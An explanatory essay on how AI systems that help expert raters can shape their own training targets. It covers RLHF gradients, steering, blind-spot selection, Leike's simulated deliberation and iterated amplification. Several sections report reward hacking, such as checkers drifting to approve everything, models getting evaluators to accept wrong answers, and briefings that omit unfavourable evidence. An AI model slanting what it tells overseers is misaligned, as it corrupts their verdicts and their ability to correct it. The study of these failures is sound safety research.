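# Circularity in training AI on expert verdicts reached with AI help

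## How a model can help define its own training target

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they preferred more common. On hard questions, these people may need help, and the most convenient source is often another AI system, sometimes a copy of the model being trained. In that case, the model influences the verdicts it is trained on.

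Suppose a hospital is training a language model to answer clinical questions. The model answers a question about how to adjust a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. A second copy of the model reads the answer and writes a briefing for a panel of doctors, summarising the relevant trials and the guideline passages that seem to apply. The doctors read both documents and score the answer between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the highly scored ones more likely. The updated model answers the next batch of questions, and a copy of it briefs the doctors. If a briefing leaves out a trial that counts against the answer, a doctor who has never read that trial will score the answer too high, and the model will learn from that score.

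In this loop, the copy that writes the briefing is the *assistant*. The doctors' score after reading the briefing is the *assisted verdict*, and the score they would have given without it is the *unassisted verdict*. The *training target* is the answer, score or ranking that training pushes the model towards, which here is the assisted verdict. *Steering* is a change in a verdict that the help causes for reasons unrelated to whether the verdict is right. Researchers can observe both kinds of verdict by asking the same people twice, once without help and once with it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts first scored teaching videos blind, which gave the researchers reference ratings made without AI influence. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, but the researchers had deliberately replaced some of the scores with ones at least two points off.

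### Training on human verdicts

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train another model, the *reward model*, to predict the human verdict. Third, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights towards higher scores. The reward model stands in for people, who could not rate every answer generated in training.

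Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to question x, the predicted chance that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% of raters favour the higher-scored answer. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measurement, and notes that optimising a model against this proxy also changes which comparisons people will see later.

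A reward model trained on AI-assisted verdicts learns to predict what experts decide with that assistance. It usually sees only the question and the answer, not the AI's briefing, so its scores reflect whatever steering the briefings commonly produced, even after experts stop using them.

For much of mathematics and programming, developers can do without expert verdicts because a program can check the result. Clinical advice and research plans have no answer key, so developers rely on experts, who may need AI help because the material can be too long or too specialised to judge in the time available. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that raters must get better as AI improves for their feedback to remain useful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 non-specialist online raters on 3,957 safety-related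 items with known answers. Committees of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model. People at that level can hardly supervise such a model without support.

### One objective, two terms

Write V(x, y, a) for the expected verdict on answer y to question x when the experts receive assistance a. Training tries to maximise its average,

J(θ) = E[ V(x, y, a) ],

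where θ stands for the model's weights. In the hospital loop the same weights produce the answer, with probability π(y | x), and the briefing, with probability π(a | x, y). The average therefore weights each verdict by a product of two probabilities, both of which depend on θ. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average fastest. If the doctors' own way of judging does not depend on θ, the product rule gives

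∇J(θ) = E[ V(x, y, a) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ V(x, y, a) · ∇ log π(a | x, y) ].

The answer term makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the assistance term makes briefings that were followed by high scores more likely. Suppose the answer about the blood thinner is wrong, and it scores 0.3 after a briefing that mentions the unfavourable trial but 0.8 after one that omits it. The assistance term then favours the omission. When the answer is correct, the same term favours the briefing that best explains why, which is useful. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases because V is the expert's verdict, whether or not that verdict is accurate.

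The sum is a standard result. *Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general theorem that when decision-making components in a network share a weight, every place that uses the weight contributes to its gradient. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) derives a similar sum for teams of language-model agents in which some make proposals and another combines them. It points out that a calculation covering only the combining step would leave out the proposers' contribution.

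In an extreme example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), an agent has only one possible action and its true reward is always 1/2. The learned reward estimate is 1/2 + θ, where θ is the agent's own parameter. At θ = 0 the estimate is exactly right and the agent cannot improve anything, yet the estimated reward still has a slope of one in θ. Following that slope "changes the model, not the policy". A hospital model with only one possible answer would be in much the same position. Its answer term would be zero, but it could still gain by writing more favourable briefings.

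Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, ran a version of this with no human in the loop. The same set of weights wrote responses to instructions and checked them against a list of requirements, and the checks supplied the reward. The reward can rise because the responses improve or because the checker becomes more permissive, which the researchers call gradient coupling. Without safeguards, the checker drifted towards approving nearly everything. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following that can be scored with simple rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Doctors would presumably notice a briefing that praised every answer, so the size of that fall is weak evidence about expert panels. But the incentive is the same, and a subtler briefing could still raise the reward without improving the answers.

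### Three routes

The assistance term gives the plainest route to circularity, *direct reward*: training credits the assistant for the verdict it helped to produce.

Developers can close that route with a *frozen assistant*, one whose weights the verdicts do not update. The answer term still leads to *blind-spot selection*. A frozen assistant catches some kinds of error and misses others. Answers whose errors it misses score better than answers whose errors it catches, so training shifts the model towards answers with errors the assistant misses.

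*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example with an AI judge in place of the doctors. Researchers trained a small language model on clinical consultations, using a fixed judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the researchers had held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The researchers mainly blame adding up the points, because it let the model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. When they grouped the same criteria so that several had to be met together, the model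 recovered about a third of the loss. The problem therefore lay more in how the points were combined than in what the judge could detect. An AI model also applied the physicians' criteria, so the fall doesn't directly measure what clinicians would have thought.

Only the held-out criteria revealed the damage. They are a partial *outside anchor*, meaning evidence about the right answer that the model did not help produce. *Health-SCORE* (2026), another medical training method, tests its models on physicians' own criteria instead of its training criteria, specifically to avoid circular evaluation. An outside anchor can also be used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to get its evaluator to answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Its accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for as few as 1% of the prompts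 prevented the collapse.

*Inherited error* passes a mistake from one round of training to the next. The doctors accept a mistake from the briefing, their verdict enters the training data, and the next model learns the mistake as part of its target. That model may then repeat the mistake in its own briefings. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training models on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge, also depends on using today's model to build its successor's target. This reuse is not itself a fault, but it becomes a problem when nothing removes the errors between rounds.

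Training a model on people's judgements can also amplify their errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" for 53% of them. An image classifier trained on those answers gave the sad response 65% of the time. Noise in the labels seems to explain the increase. A classifier trained on otherwise accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad" reproduced only that tilt, while one trained on random labels with the same tilt called every group sad. Expert verdicts are also noisy on questions where experts disagree a great deal, so training on them could amplify errors in the same way.

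None of these routes requires intent. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that when a system learns its reward while pursuing it, human feedback becomes something for the system to optimise. They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift the expected result of that process. The agent in their paper considers this result when choosing its actions. Ordinary training doesn't require such foresight, because it reinforces whatever earned high scores and trains the model to imitate the data.

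Removing the assistance term from the calculation also doesn't protect an assistant that still shares weights with the answering model. If a model's confident tone earned its answers good scores, it may write its briefings in the same tone. The best evidence for this kind of carry-over comes from image generators. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) let a generator judge its own pictures but blocked the reward from training the judge directly. They compared a frozen judge with one that shared the generator's changing weights, testing both on a fixed set of good and bad examples. Training the generator damaged the shared judge as a side effect. Its ranking score fell to 0.630, while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.812, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

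Accuracy on an independent test also fell with the frozen judge, by 7.6 points compared with 9.4 with the shared judge, because the generator produced pictures that the frozen judge overrated. When Chen and Pan refreshed the judge on its own labels, its agreement with outside scorers recovered briefly, but the peak after each refresh fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Blind-spot selection, inherited error and carry-over through shared weights thus all occurred in one experiment, though it used pictures and had no human judges.

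The evidence on carry-over is thinner for language models. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) deliberately uses the same weights for a report writer and its evaluator, so that training the evaluator also changes the representations the writer uses. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its moral arguments and found that it became more decisive but also more pliable. The study had no comparison run against a fixed judge, so the results don't show whether self-judging was the cause.

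### A toy example of drift

A small calculation shows how a slight bias can build up over the rounds. It is an illustration and comes from no data. Take answers of one kind, to which the experts would give the score v0 on their own. In round t the assistant's briefing suggests the score a(t). The experts give weight w to the assistant and 1 − w to their own view, each round adds a small bias b, and the next assistant learns to reproduce the verdict that results:

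a(t+1) = (1 − w) · v0 + w · a(t) + b.

The process settles where a(t+1) = a(t), at v0 + b/(1 − w). If b = 0.02 and the assistant starts at v0, the verdict moves away from the experts' own score as follows.

| Weight on the assistant | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| w = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
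| w = 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | none; it keeps rising |

In this example, only the experts' own view counteracts the bias, with a strength of 1 − w. At w = 0.9, the final shift is ten times the bias added in each round, but a reviewer comparing consecutive rounds would see changes of at most 0.02. At w = 1, nothing counteracts the bias, and the score climbs until it reaches the top of the scale. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a parallel from search engines, where the keyword method BM25 earns a perfect mark if the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 it returns.

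Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Very loosely, this suggests that w is about a third in practice, which would make the final shift 0.03. But these were quick judgements about faces, and a doctor facing twenty unread trials might rely on the briefing far more.

The toy's largest omission is that help can carry true information. The toy measures distance from the experts' unaided score, which is not the same as error. If v0 is 0.50 and the right score is 0.70, a shift of 0.20 makes the verdict exactly right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both forms of AI help were associated with a gain of more than 30 percentage points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Yet on the items that the model got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw three candidate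 answers from it. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the differences. They do suggest that the same assistance can inform people on one item and mislead them on another, which a single number b cannot represent.

The toy model also keeps w and b constant, although experts might learn to distrust a poor assistant, and it assumes that each new assistant copies the last verdict perfectly. It holds v0 fixed as well, which may be too optimistic. Glickman and Sharot had a new group of people judge each set of faces before seeing the biased classifier's response. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to an average of 56.3% during the sessions with the classifier, and reached 61.4% in the last block.

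## Panels that deliberate with AI help

In the hospital example, each doctor read a briefing and gave a score. In some proposals, the target is instead what a group of people would decide after studying and debating a question with AI help. Group members can correct one person's mistake, but they are much less likely to correct one that they all took from the same assistant.

Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) describes such a scheme for questions about values, like whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, drew on deliberative democracy, in which a small group of randomly chosen citizens (a *mini-public*) studies a policy question and reaches a decision. Running a representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of value questions, some of which need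 a provisional answer within minutes. Leike therefore proposes having a language model simulate the deliberation. He presents the simulation as a cheap approximation and wants people to keep making the important decisions.

### Leike's four steps

Developers first collect questions about values, leaving out mathematics and purely factual matters. They then hire people from varied backgrounds and record them deliberating. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views. An AI system researches the question and writes an overview of the competing arguments and the scientific uncertainty, roughly in the style of Wikipedia. The participants question an AI assistant, debate with one another and explain their decisions. An AI system can also act as a neutral facilitator. Leike's principle is that AI should do as much of the intellectual work as possible so that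 people can concentrate on the value judgements.

In the third step, developers fine-tune a language model to imitate the recordings, giving it each participant's background text so that it learns how a person with that background would contribute to a discussion. For a new question, several copies of the model, each with a different background, deliberate with the same kinds of AI help the people had. A vote or a negotiated compromise then turns their views into one answer.

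Leike imagines a button in ChatGPT for disputing a response. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, and if the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training. If ChatGPT also wrote the overviews for the original participants, it would have helped shape the standard later used to correct it. The main risk is inherited error, because imitation does not reward the assistant for producing a favourable verdict. But the assistant could introduce the error twice, when briefing the real participants and when briefing the simulated ones.

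Leike suggests three measures of whether the simulation is faithful. Developers could check how well the model predicts the recorded text, but he thinks this mostly captures unimportant choices of wording. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. Developers could also compare the simulated panel's decision with a real panel's decision on the same question, which is the measure closest to what he cares about and the most expensive. None of the three would detect steering by an assistant that both panels used. If a slanted overview sways the real panel and the simulation reproduces the effect, the two will agree. A comparison with a real panel that deliberated without the assistant, or with a different one, would be more informative.

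Leike recognises that someone who knows nothing about a topic may not know which questions to ask, and he wonders how to help them get started without steering them onto one track that affects the final decision. He suggests working explicitly to reduce the assistant's bias, but concedes that the assistants of 2023 were not truthful enough and that even Wikipedia is not fully neutral. He would also rerun simulated deliberations with the same assistant but different participants and voting rules, to see whether the result holds.

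Steering is also harder to define when the question is about values. As Leike notes, people's values tend to change when they become better educated and think more critically, so a change of mind after a briefing doesn't prove that someone was steered.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the concerns that companies might hand-pick the jury to get the results they want, and that the scheme would tie the future to the opinions of a dozen people from 2025. Leike would address the second concern by repeating the first three steps as moral views change. Neither text discusses a drawback of repetition: each new round lets the latest assistant influence the participants, whereas old recordings are at least independent of later models. The essay's summary of the scheme has the jury consult experts and mentions no AI assistant. That version would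 keep the model out of the recordings, but developers would have to pay for the experts' time.

### Evidence from the Habermas Machine

Researchers have tested AI help in real group discussions, though mostly on political questions. In a 2024 study, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models designed to find common ground between people who disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

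Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group one or more of the leading drafts. In the study, members ranked these statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The system revised it, members ranked the new versions, and they then chose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

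Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided after the process. When the researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample, different groups moved in the same direction on certain topics.

Those results show that opinions moved, but not why. They could have moved the same way because a good argument came up in every group, or because the mediator had a slight lean that affected every group. The mediator did shift weight between factions without being asked to. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minority views more than their share.

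The researchers fine-tuned both models on feedback from earlier rounds of the same procedure, so the mediator learned from the reactions of people it had mediated. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the predicted vote contributed most to the high endorsement. Choosing the draft with the best predicted vote out of 32 therefore favours approval even if nobody updates the models' weights.

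Approval is a sensible goal for a mediator but would be a poor one for an assistant to a medical panel, because a statement can win wide approval by leaving out the point in dispute. The design also has participants write down their own opinions before they see any AI text. This would work well for expert panels too, because it leaves a record to compare with their later views.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues want developers to build principles of fairness into the system's design and to monitor it with interpretability tools, which examine how a model reaches its outputs. They also warn that the reward model may misjudge people who use non-standard English. *AI and Democratic Publics* is more sceptical of the approach as a whole. It argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on randomly selected panels and too little on the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour.

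### A panel split six to four

Suppose ten experts consider whether an AI-written treatment plan is safe. After each studies it alone, six say yes and four say no. An AI assistant then circulates a briefing that favours yes. If each of the four dissenters independently switches with probability one half and nobody in the majority switches, the expected split is 8–2. The chance that at least one dissenter switches is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

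If the briefing had favoured no and each member of the majority had switched with the same probability, the expected split would have been 3–7, and the same ten people would have rejected the plan. Divided panels are easier to sway because fewer votes decide the outcome. Reversing a 6–4 verdict takes two switches, while reversing a unanimous one takes six. Experts facing a close question are probably also less sure of their answers, and so more easily persuaded to switch.

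The extra votes can also affect training. If developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to individual votes between two plans, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and an 80% preference to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The briefing therefore more than triples the learned gap without changing which plan wins. Training on the majority verdict alone would remove this difference from the training data, but a developer who discarded close votes as unreliable would now keep the example.

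An 8–2 tally cannot show why the dissenters switched. The briefing may have described a sound trial that they had missed, or it may have omitted the trial that had justified their doubts. If two switches are equally likely under both explanations, the tally gives no reason to favour either. The experts' written reasons would help somewhat, but people who accept a one-sided briefing will often repeat its arguments sincerely.

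### Deferring to a wiser self

Calling a verdict steered implies some idea of what the experts would have concluded without steering. An older line of work takes that kind of hypothetical conclusion as its goal. Leike describes his scheme as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

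In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed a more formal definition under the name "indirect normativity". In his scenario, a hypothetical person in a simulated environment has enormous computing power and as much time as they need to write down what an AI system should pursue. The AI's goal is whatever that person would eventually write. Nobody runs the simulation, so the AI has to reason about its likely result. Flattering or misleading people today would not change what the hypothetical person concludes. But that person may well build AI helpers while reflecting, and those helpers could steer the reflection.

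Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, break the long reflection into short steps. Their report is about getting an AI system to answer honestly about things it knows but people can't see, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they assume this works and use the honest answers to define a goal.

The AI considers many possible future versions of its user, such as the user tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight and the user tomorrow if it doesn't. The user asks the AI what happens to each version and picks the one they would most trust to decide, called H1. The AI then predicts whom H1 would pick in the same way, called H2, and the process continues. The AI chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

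Each choice is meant to be easy. The user may only need to notice that one version of tomorrow's self has missed a meal, and does not have to judge whether some distant society has good values. The AI can keep people safe and preserve their options while they work out what they want. It does not have to predict the last person's opinions in any detail.

Small errors can still add up along the chain. Suppose there is one step a day for five years, and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting error that nobody notices. The chance of getting through all 1,826 steps without such an error is 0.999^1826, or about 16%. This calculation ignores the possibility that later people might find and undo some errors. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already run it in ordinary life, where today's choices determine who will be choosing tomorrow. AI help may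 increase the risk. The report recommends using it to choose between delegates, for example through a debate between two AI systems, so an assistant could influence every link.

Short steps make obvious harm easy to see but do not rule out subtle manipulation. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips to exist selects a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing looks wrong on any single day, and the viewer's considered opinion ends up supporting the marketer.

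The proposed defence assumes that manipulation is rare unless somebody carefully selects for it. Before watching, the viewer would have been indifferent between many possible advertisements. Suppose only one in 1,000 of these leads to the love of paperclips. Averaged over all 1,000 futures, support for the paperclip plan is about 0.1%, so the AI should not pursue it. The defence doesn't require anybody to understand how the advertisement works, or even to detect the manipulation.

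The report's second safeguard is that the person who evaluates a future should not live in it, so that making its inhabitants easy to please cannot improve its rating.

Christiano and colleagues call the averaging idea their current best guess and describe several ways it could fail. The AI may be unable to work out what would have happened under other advertisements, especially if it is less capable than the manipulator. Averaging also gives the wrong answer if most of the alternatives impair people's judgement. For example, if most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad and only the normal mixture keeps them sane, an average over all the mixtures would reflect the mad conclusions.

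### Giving panels different assistants

A version of the averaging idea is practical for expert panels. Like the advertisement, a briefing is one of many that the experts could have received and that would have looked just as reasonable beforehand. Developers can test the effects of some of these alternatives by randomly assigning similar experts to panels whose assistants have different leanings. One panel's assistant might present the case for the treatment plan and another's the case against it, while a third panel deliberates without AI. The experts on all three panels should record their opinions before they start.

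If p₁ is the share of yes votes with the favourable assistant and p₂ the share with the unfavourable one, p₁ − p₂ measures how much the verdict depends on which assistant the panel used. The table gives invented results for panels that each began split 6–4.

| Favourable assistant | Unfavourable assistant | No assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 | 3–7 | 6–4 | The verdict depends on which assistant the panel had |
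| 8–2 | 8–2 | 6–4 | Both assistants supplied the same evidence, or made the same omission |
| 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | The help made little difference to the vote |

The gap in the first row is 0.5. That should make a developer reluctant to train on either verdict, but it does not show which panel was right. The favourable assistant may have reported a decisive trial that the other one withheld. A sensible next step would be to give each panel the other's briefing and see which members change their votes.

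Detecting smaller effects takes many people. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), finding a gap of 0.2 when votes are roughly even requires about 100 independent experts for each assistant. Experts who deliberate together influence one another, so even more would be needed. Few developers could afford this for every question, but they could test a random sample of questions and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

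*EduPanel* used a simpler form of this test by altering scores. Changing whole briefings would be a better test for deliberating panels, because an assistant can mislead by selecting evidence without giving a score.

The second row of the table is the hardest to interpret because two assistants built from the same base model may argue for opposite conclusions and still both miss the relevant trial. Building them from different models would help, but models trained on similar text can share gaps in their knowledge. For the treatment plan, developers could look for the missing evidence in patients' later outcomes, or ask a specialist to search the literature without seeing either briefing.

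## Iterated amplification and its intended bootstrapping

Giving panels different assistants can show that help changed a verdict, but it requires many experts and doesn't improve the help. In 2014, Paul Christiano began proposing training schemes based on what he called *bootstrapping*, in which developers use today's model to help produce a better training target for its successor.

Christiano's first version, approval-directed bootstrapping, involves a person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Arthur takes the action that Hugh would rate most highly. Hugh is the *overseer*, the person whose judgement supplies the training target. Arthur can only be as good as Hugh's ratings, so Christiano lets Hugh consult Arthur before rating an action.

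Suppose Arthur, an AI overseen by a human named Hugh, is about to pay an invoice. The payment's rating is the one Hugh would give if someone stopped Arthur and asked Hugh to rate it. Developers do this in a fraction of cases and train a model on Hugh's answers to predict his ratings in the rest. Before he answers, Hugh can ask another copy of Arthur whether the supplier delivered the goods. Hugh also oversees that copy, with help from further copies, and so on without end. At first Arthur knows too little to be useful, so Hugh judges more or less alone. As Arthur learns, the pair producing the ratings becomes more capable.

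When Hugh is asked about an action instead of Arthur taking it, the action's effects can't influence his rating. For example, an action can't earn a higher rating by putting Hugh in a good mood. Arthur's help can still influence the rating, though. If the copy wrongly tells Hugh that the goods arrived, he approves the payment and Arthur learns to make more payments like it. The 2014 version doesn't require the copy's question to be easier than Hugh's own.

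### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a working algorithm called *iterated amplification*. They write H for the human expert and X for the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Developers draw a question from a broad collection.
2. H asks a smaller question that would help to answer it.
3. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H and X repeat this a fixed number of times.
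4. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
5. Training adjusts X to predict that answer from the original question alone.

The overseer is a human expert, H, working with several copies of X, the model being trained. X answers at random at first, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions in the next round. If everything works, X eventually approximates the conclusions of an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it may reach them in a completely different way.

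Asking a person at every step would be impractical, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies. H′ then produces the training data for X. H has to keep supplying new examples because X's replies change during training.

In the experiments, a hand-written program replaced a person in the role of H on five mathematical tasks. X was a small neural network that never received the correct answers to the full questions.

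| Task | Question for X | What the program could look up | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do up to 63 steps of a permutation lead? | One step | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | One definition, or one value of the function used | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | A random neighbour, whether two points are connected, a point's own label | 20,000 |
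| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | A random neighbour, whether a direct link exists | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all function values that match a pattern? | One value | 10,000 |

A model trained with iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than answering it.

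The lookups matter most for circularity because they gave every task a source of correct answers outside X. When the program looked up one of the facts in the third column, it received the correct answer directly rather than through X.

### Four steps from 1

A small permutation shows how the anchor works. It sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1, and the expert can look up only single steps. To find where four steps from 1 lead, the expert asks X where two steps from 1 lead and gets the answer 3. The expert then asks where two steps from 3 lead and gets 5. The training target for the four-step question is therefore 5, which is correct.

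Now suppose X wrongly answers that two steps from 1 lead to 4. The expert then asks about two steps from 4, and X correctly answers 1. The four-step question gets the target 1, so X has helped to produce a wrong target for itself. But the two-step question also comes up in training, and the expert can answer it without X by looking up the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. This gives the target 3 regardless of X's error. Once X has learned this, the next four-step question gets the right target again.

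If σ(x) is where one step from x leads, the program used the rules

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Each target depends on X's answers to questions about half as long, and the halving stops at single steps. A mistake can spread to longer questions, but it can't reinforce itself as it could in the toy example of drift, where each verdict depended on the assistant's previous verdict on the same question.

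An expert who isn't sure whether a housing policy is fair might ask X whether it treats people justly. If X says yes, the expert concludes that the policy is fair. Training then teaches X to call it fair, which makes another yes likely when the expert next asks about justice. If X had started with no, the same process would have settled on no. Both answers are stable, and X predicts the expert's verdict perfectly in either case. The expert can't look up anything that would favour one answer over the other.

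A better split would ask whether two families with the same income and needs get the same offer, which somebody can check in the records. The expert would still have to decide how much a difference in offers matters when the policy also favours people who already live nearby. Christiano and colleagues intend such value judgements to come from H. They have no external measure of a good answer, so the only standard is how H combines the parts.

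### Conditions for sound bootstrapping

Four features distinguish the permutation example from the fairness question or the hospital loop. The expert gets help on easier questions, and the chain of questions ends in judgements that need no help. X is trained to match the target, not to raise a score, and the expert adds information in every round. Christiano and colleagues don't present these as a list of requirements, but their algorithm relies on each of them to some degree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says more broadly that developers using any such method need good reasons to believe that human oversight will extend correctly to situations people can't understand directly.

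The shortest-path task shows that the questions put to X need not always be easier than the original. To find the first step of a route, the program asked X that same question. It then drew a second candidate, either another suggestion from X or a random neighbour of the starting point. It looked up whether each candidate had a direct link from the starting point, asked X for distances if both did, and kept the candidate closer to the destination. X learned the task even though the program had repeated the question, because a bad suggestion could lose to a random alternative. The fairness question has neither an easier part nor a competing answer that H could test.

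**Judgements that need no help.** OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network security as its example. Nobody can assess the safety of a large network at a glance, but a person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. These unaided judgements can still be wrong. An analyst who has never seen a certain kind of attack will judge the same line harmless every time, and further rounds of training will spread that error to every question that depends on the judgement.

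Training X on the answer A that H assembled for question Q reduces the loss −log p(A | Q), where p(A | Q) is the probability X gives to A when asked Q. The loss treats A as fixed data, so the copies of X that answered the smaller questions aren't rewarded for what H concluded, and nothing in the loss corresponds to the assistance term in the hospital loop. This removes the incentive to steer H but doesn't make A correct, as the fairness question shows. Matching A in training also doesn't determine what X will do on unfamiliar questions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, therefore assesses iterated amplification separately on outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues it).

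Christiano and colleagues also allow a version with reinforcement learning, and they suspect that many important applications would use it. Developers would learn a reward function from H's assisted judgements and train X to maximise it. That brings back blind-spot selection. Suppose H and the copies would have written a treatment plan worth 0.7. X instead finds a plan that they rate at 0.9 because they all miss a drug interaction, though its real worth is 0.3. Reinforcement learning then trains X to produce this plan, whereas imitation would have trained it to produce the first one. If developers also pass the reward for the final answer back to the copies that helped, direct reward returns as well. They can avoid this by judging and rewarding each smaller answer separately.

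Early in training, the expert H supplies nearly all the new information. Christiano and colleagues expect this to change, since H might also delegate the choice of subquestions once X is very sophisticated, and X could help weigh the answers. With enough delegation, a question about lookups would become more like the fairness question, because X would largely determine both its answers and the targets used to train it. Their rule for moving to harder problems wouldn't detect this change. They raised the difficulty whenever X matched at least 85% of its own targets, excluding inconclusive ones. This agreement is a fair sign of progress on mathematical tasks with true lookups, but an X that had settled on an arbitrary answer about fairness would score 100%.

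### Errors that build up

Even when all four conditions hold, mistakes add up on the way from short questions to long ones. A rough upper limit is easy to work out for the permutation. Let ε be the chance that X fails to reproduce a target it has been trained on. Two- and three-step questions have correct targets, so X gets them wrong with probability ε. A question of four to seven steps needs two of those answers and then has to be learned itself, which gives at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. The limit roughly doubles at each further level:

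| Length of question | Highest chance of error | If ε = 0.1% | If ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 steps | ε | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4–7 | 3ε | 0.3% | 3% |
| 8–15 | 7ε | 0.7% | 7% |
| 16–31 | 15ε | 1.5% | 15% |
| 32–63 | 31ε | 3.1% | 31% |

Christiano and colleagues measured a milder form of the same pattern. At each level, the program working with copies of X was slightly less accurate than X alone had been one level down, because several replies had to be right at once. The researchers took two precautions. The copies used a running average of X's recent weights, which seemed to make training more stable in early experiments. When the replies contradicted one another, the program returned a question mark instead of guessing.

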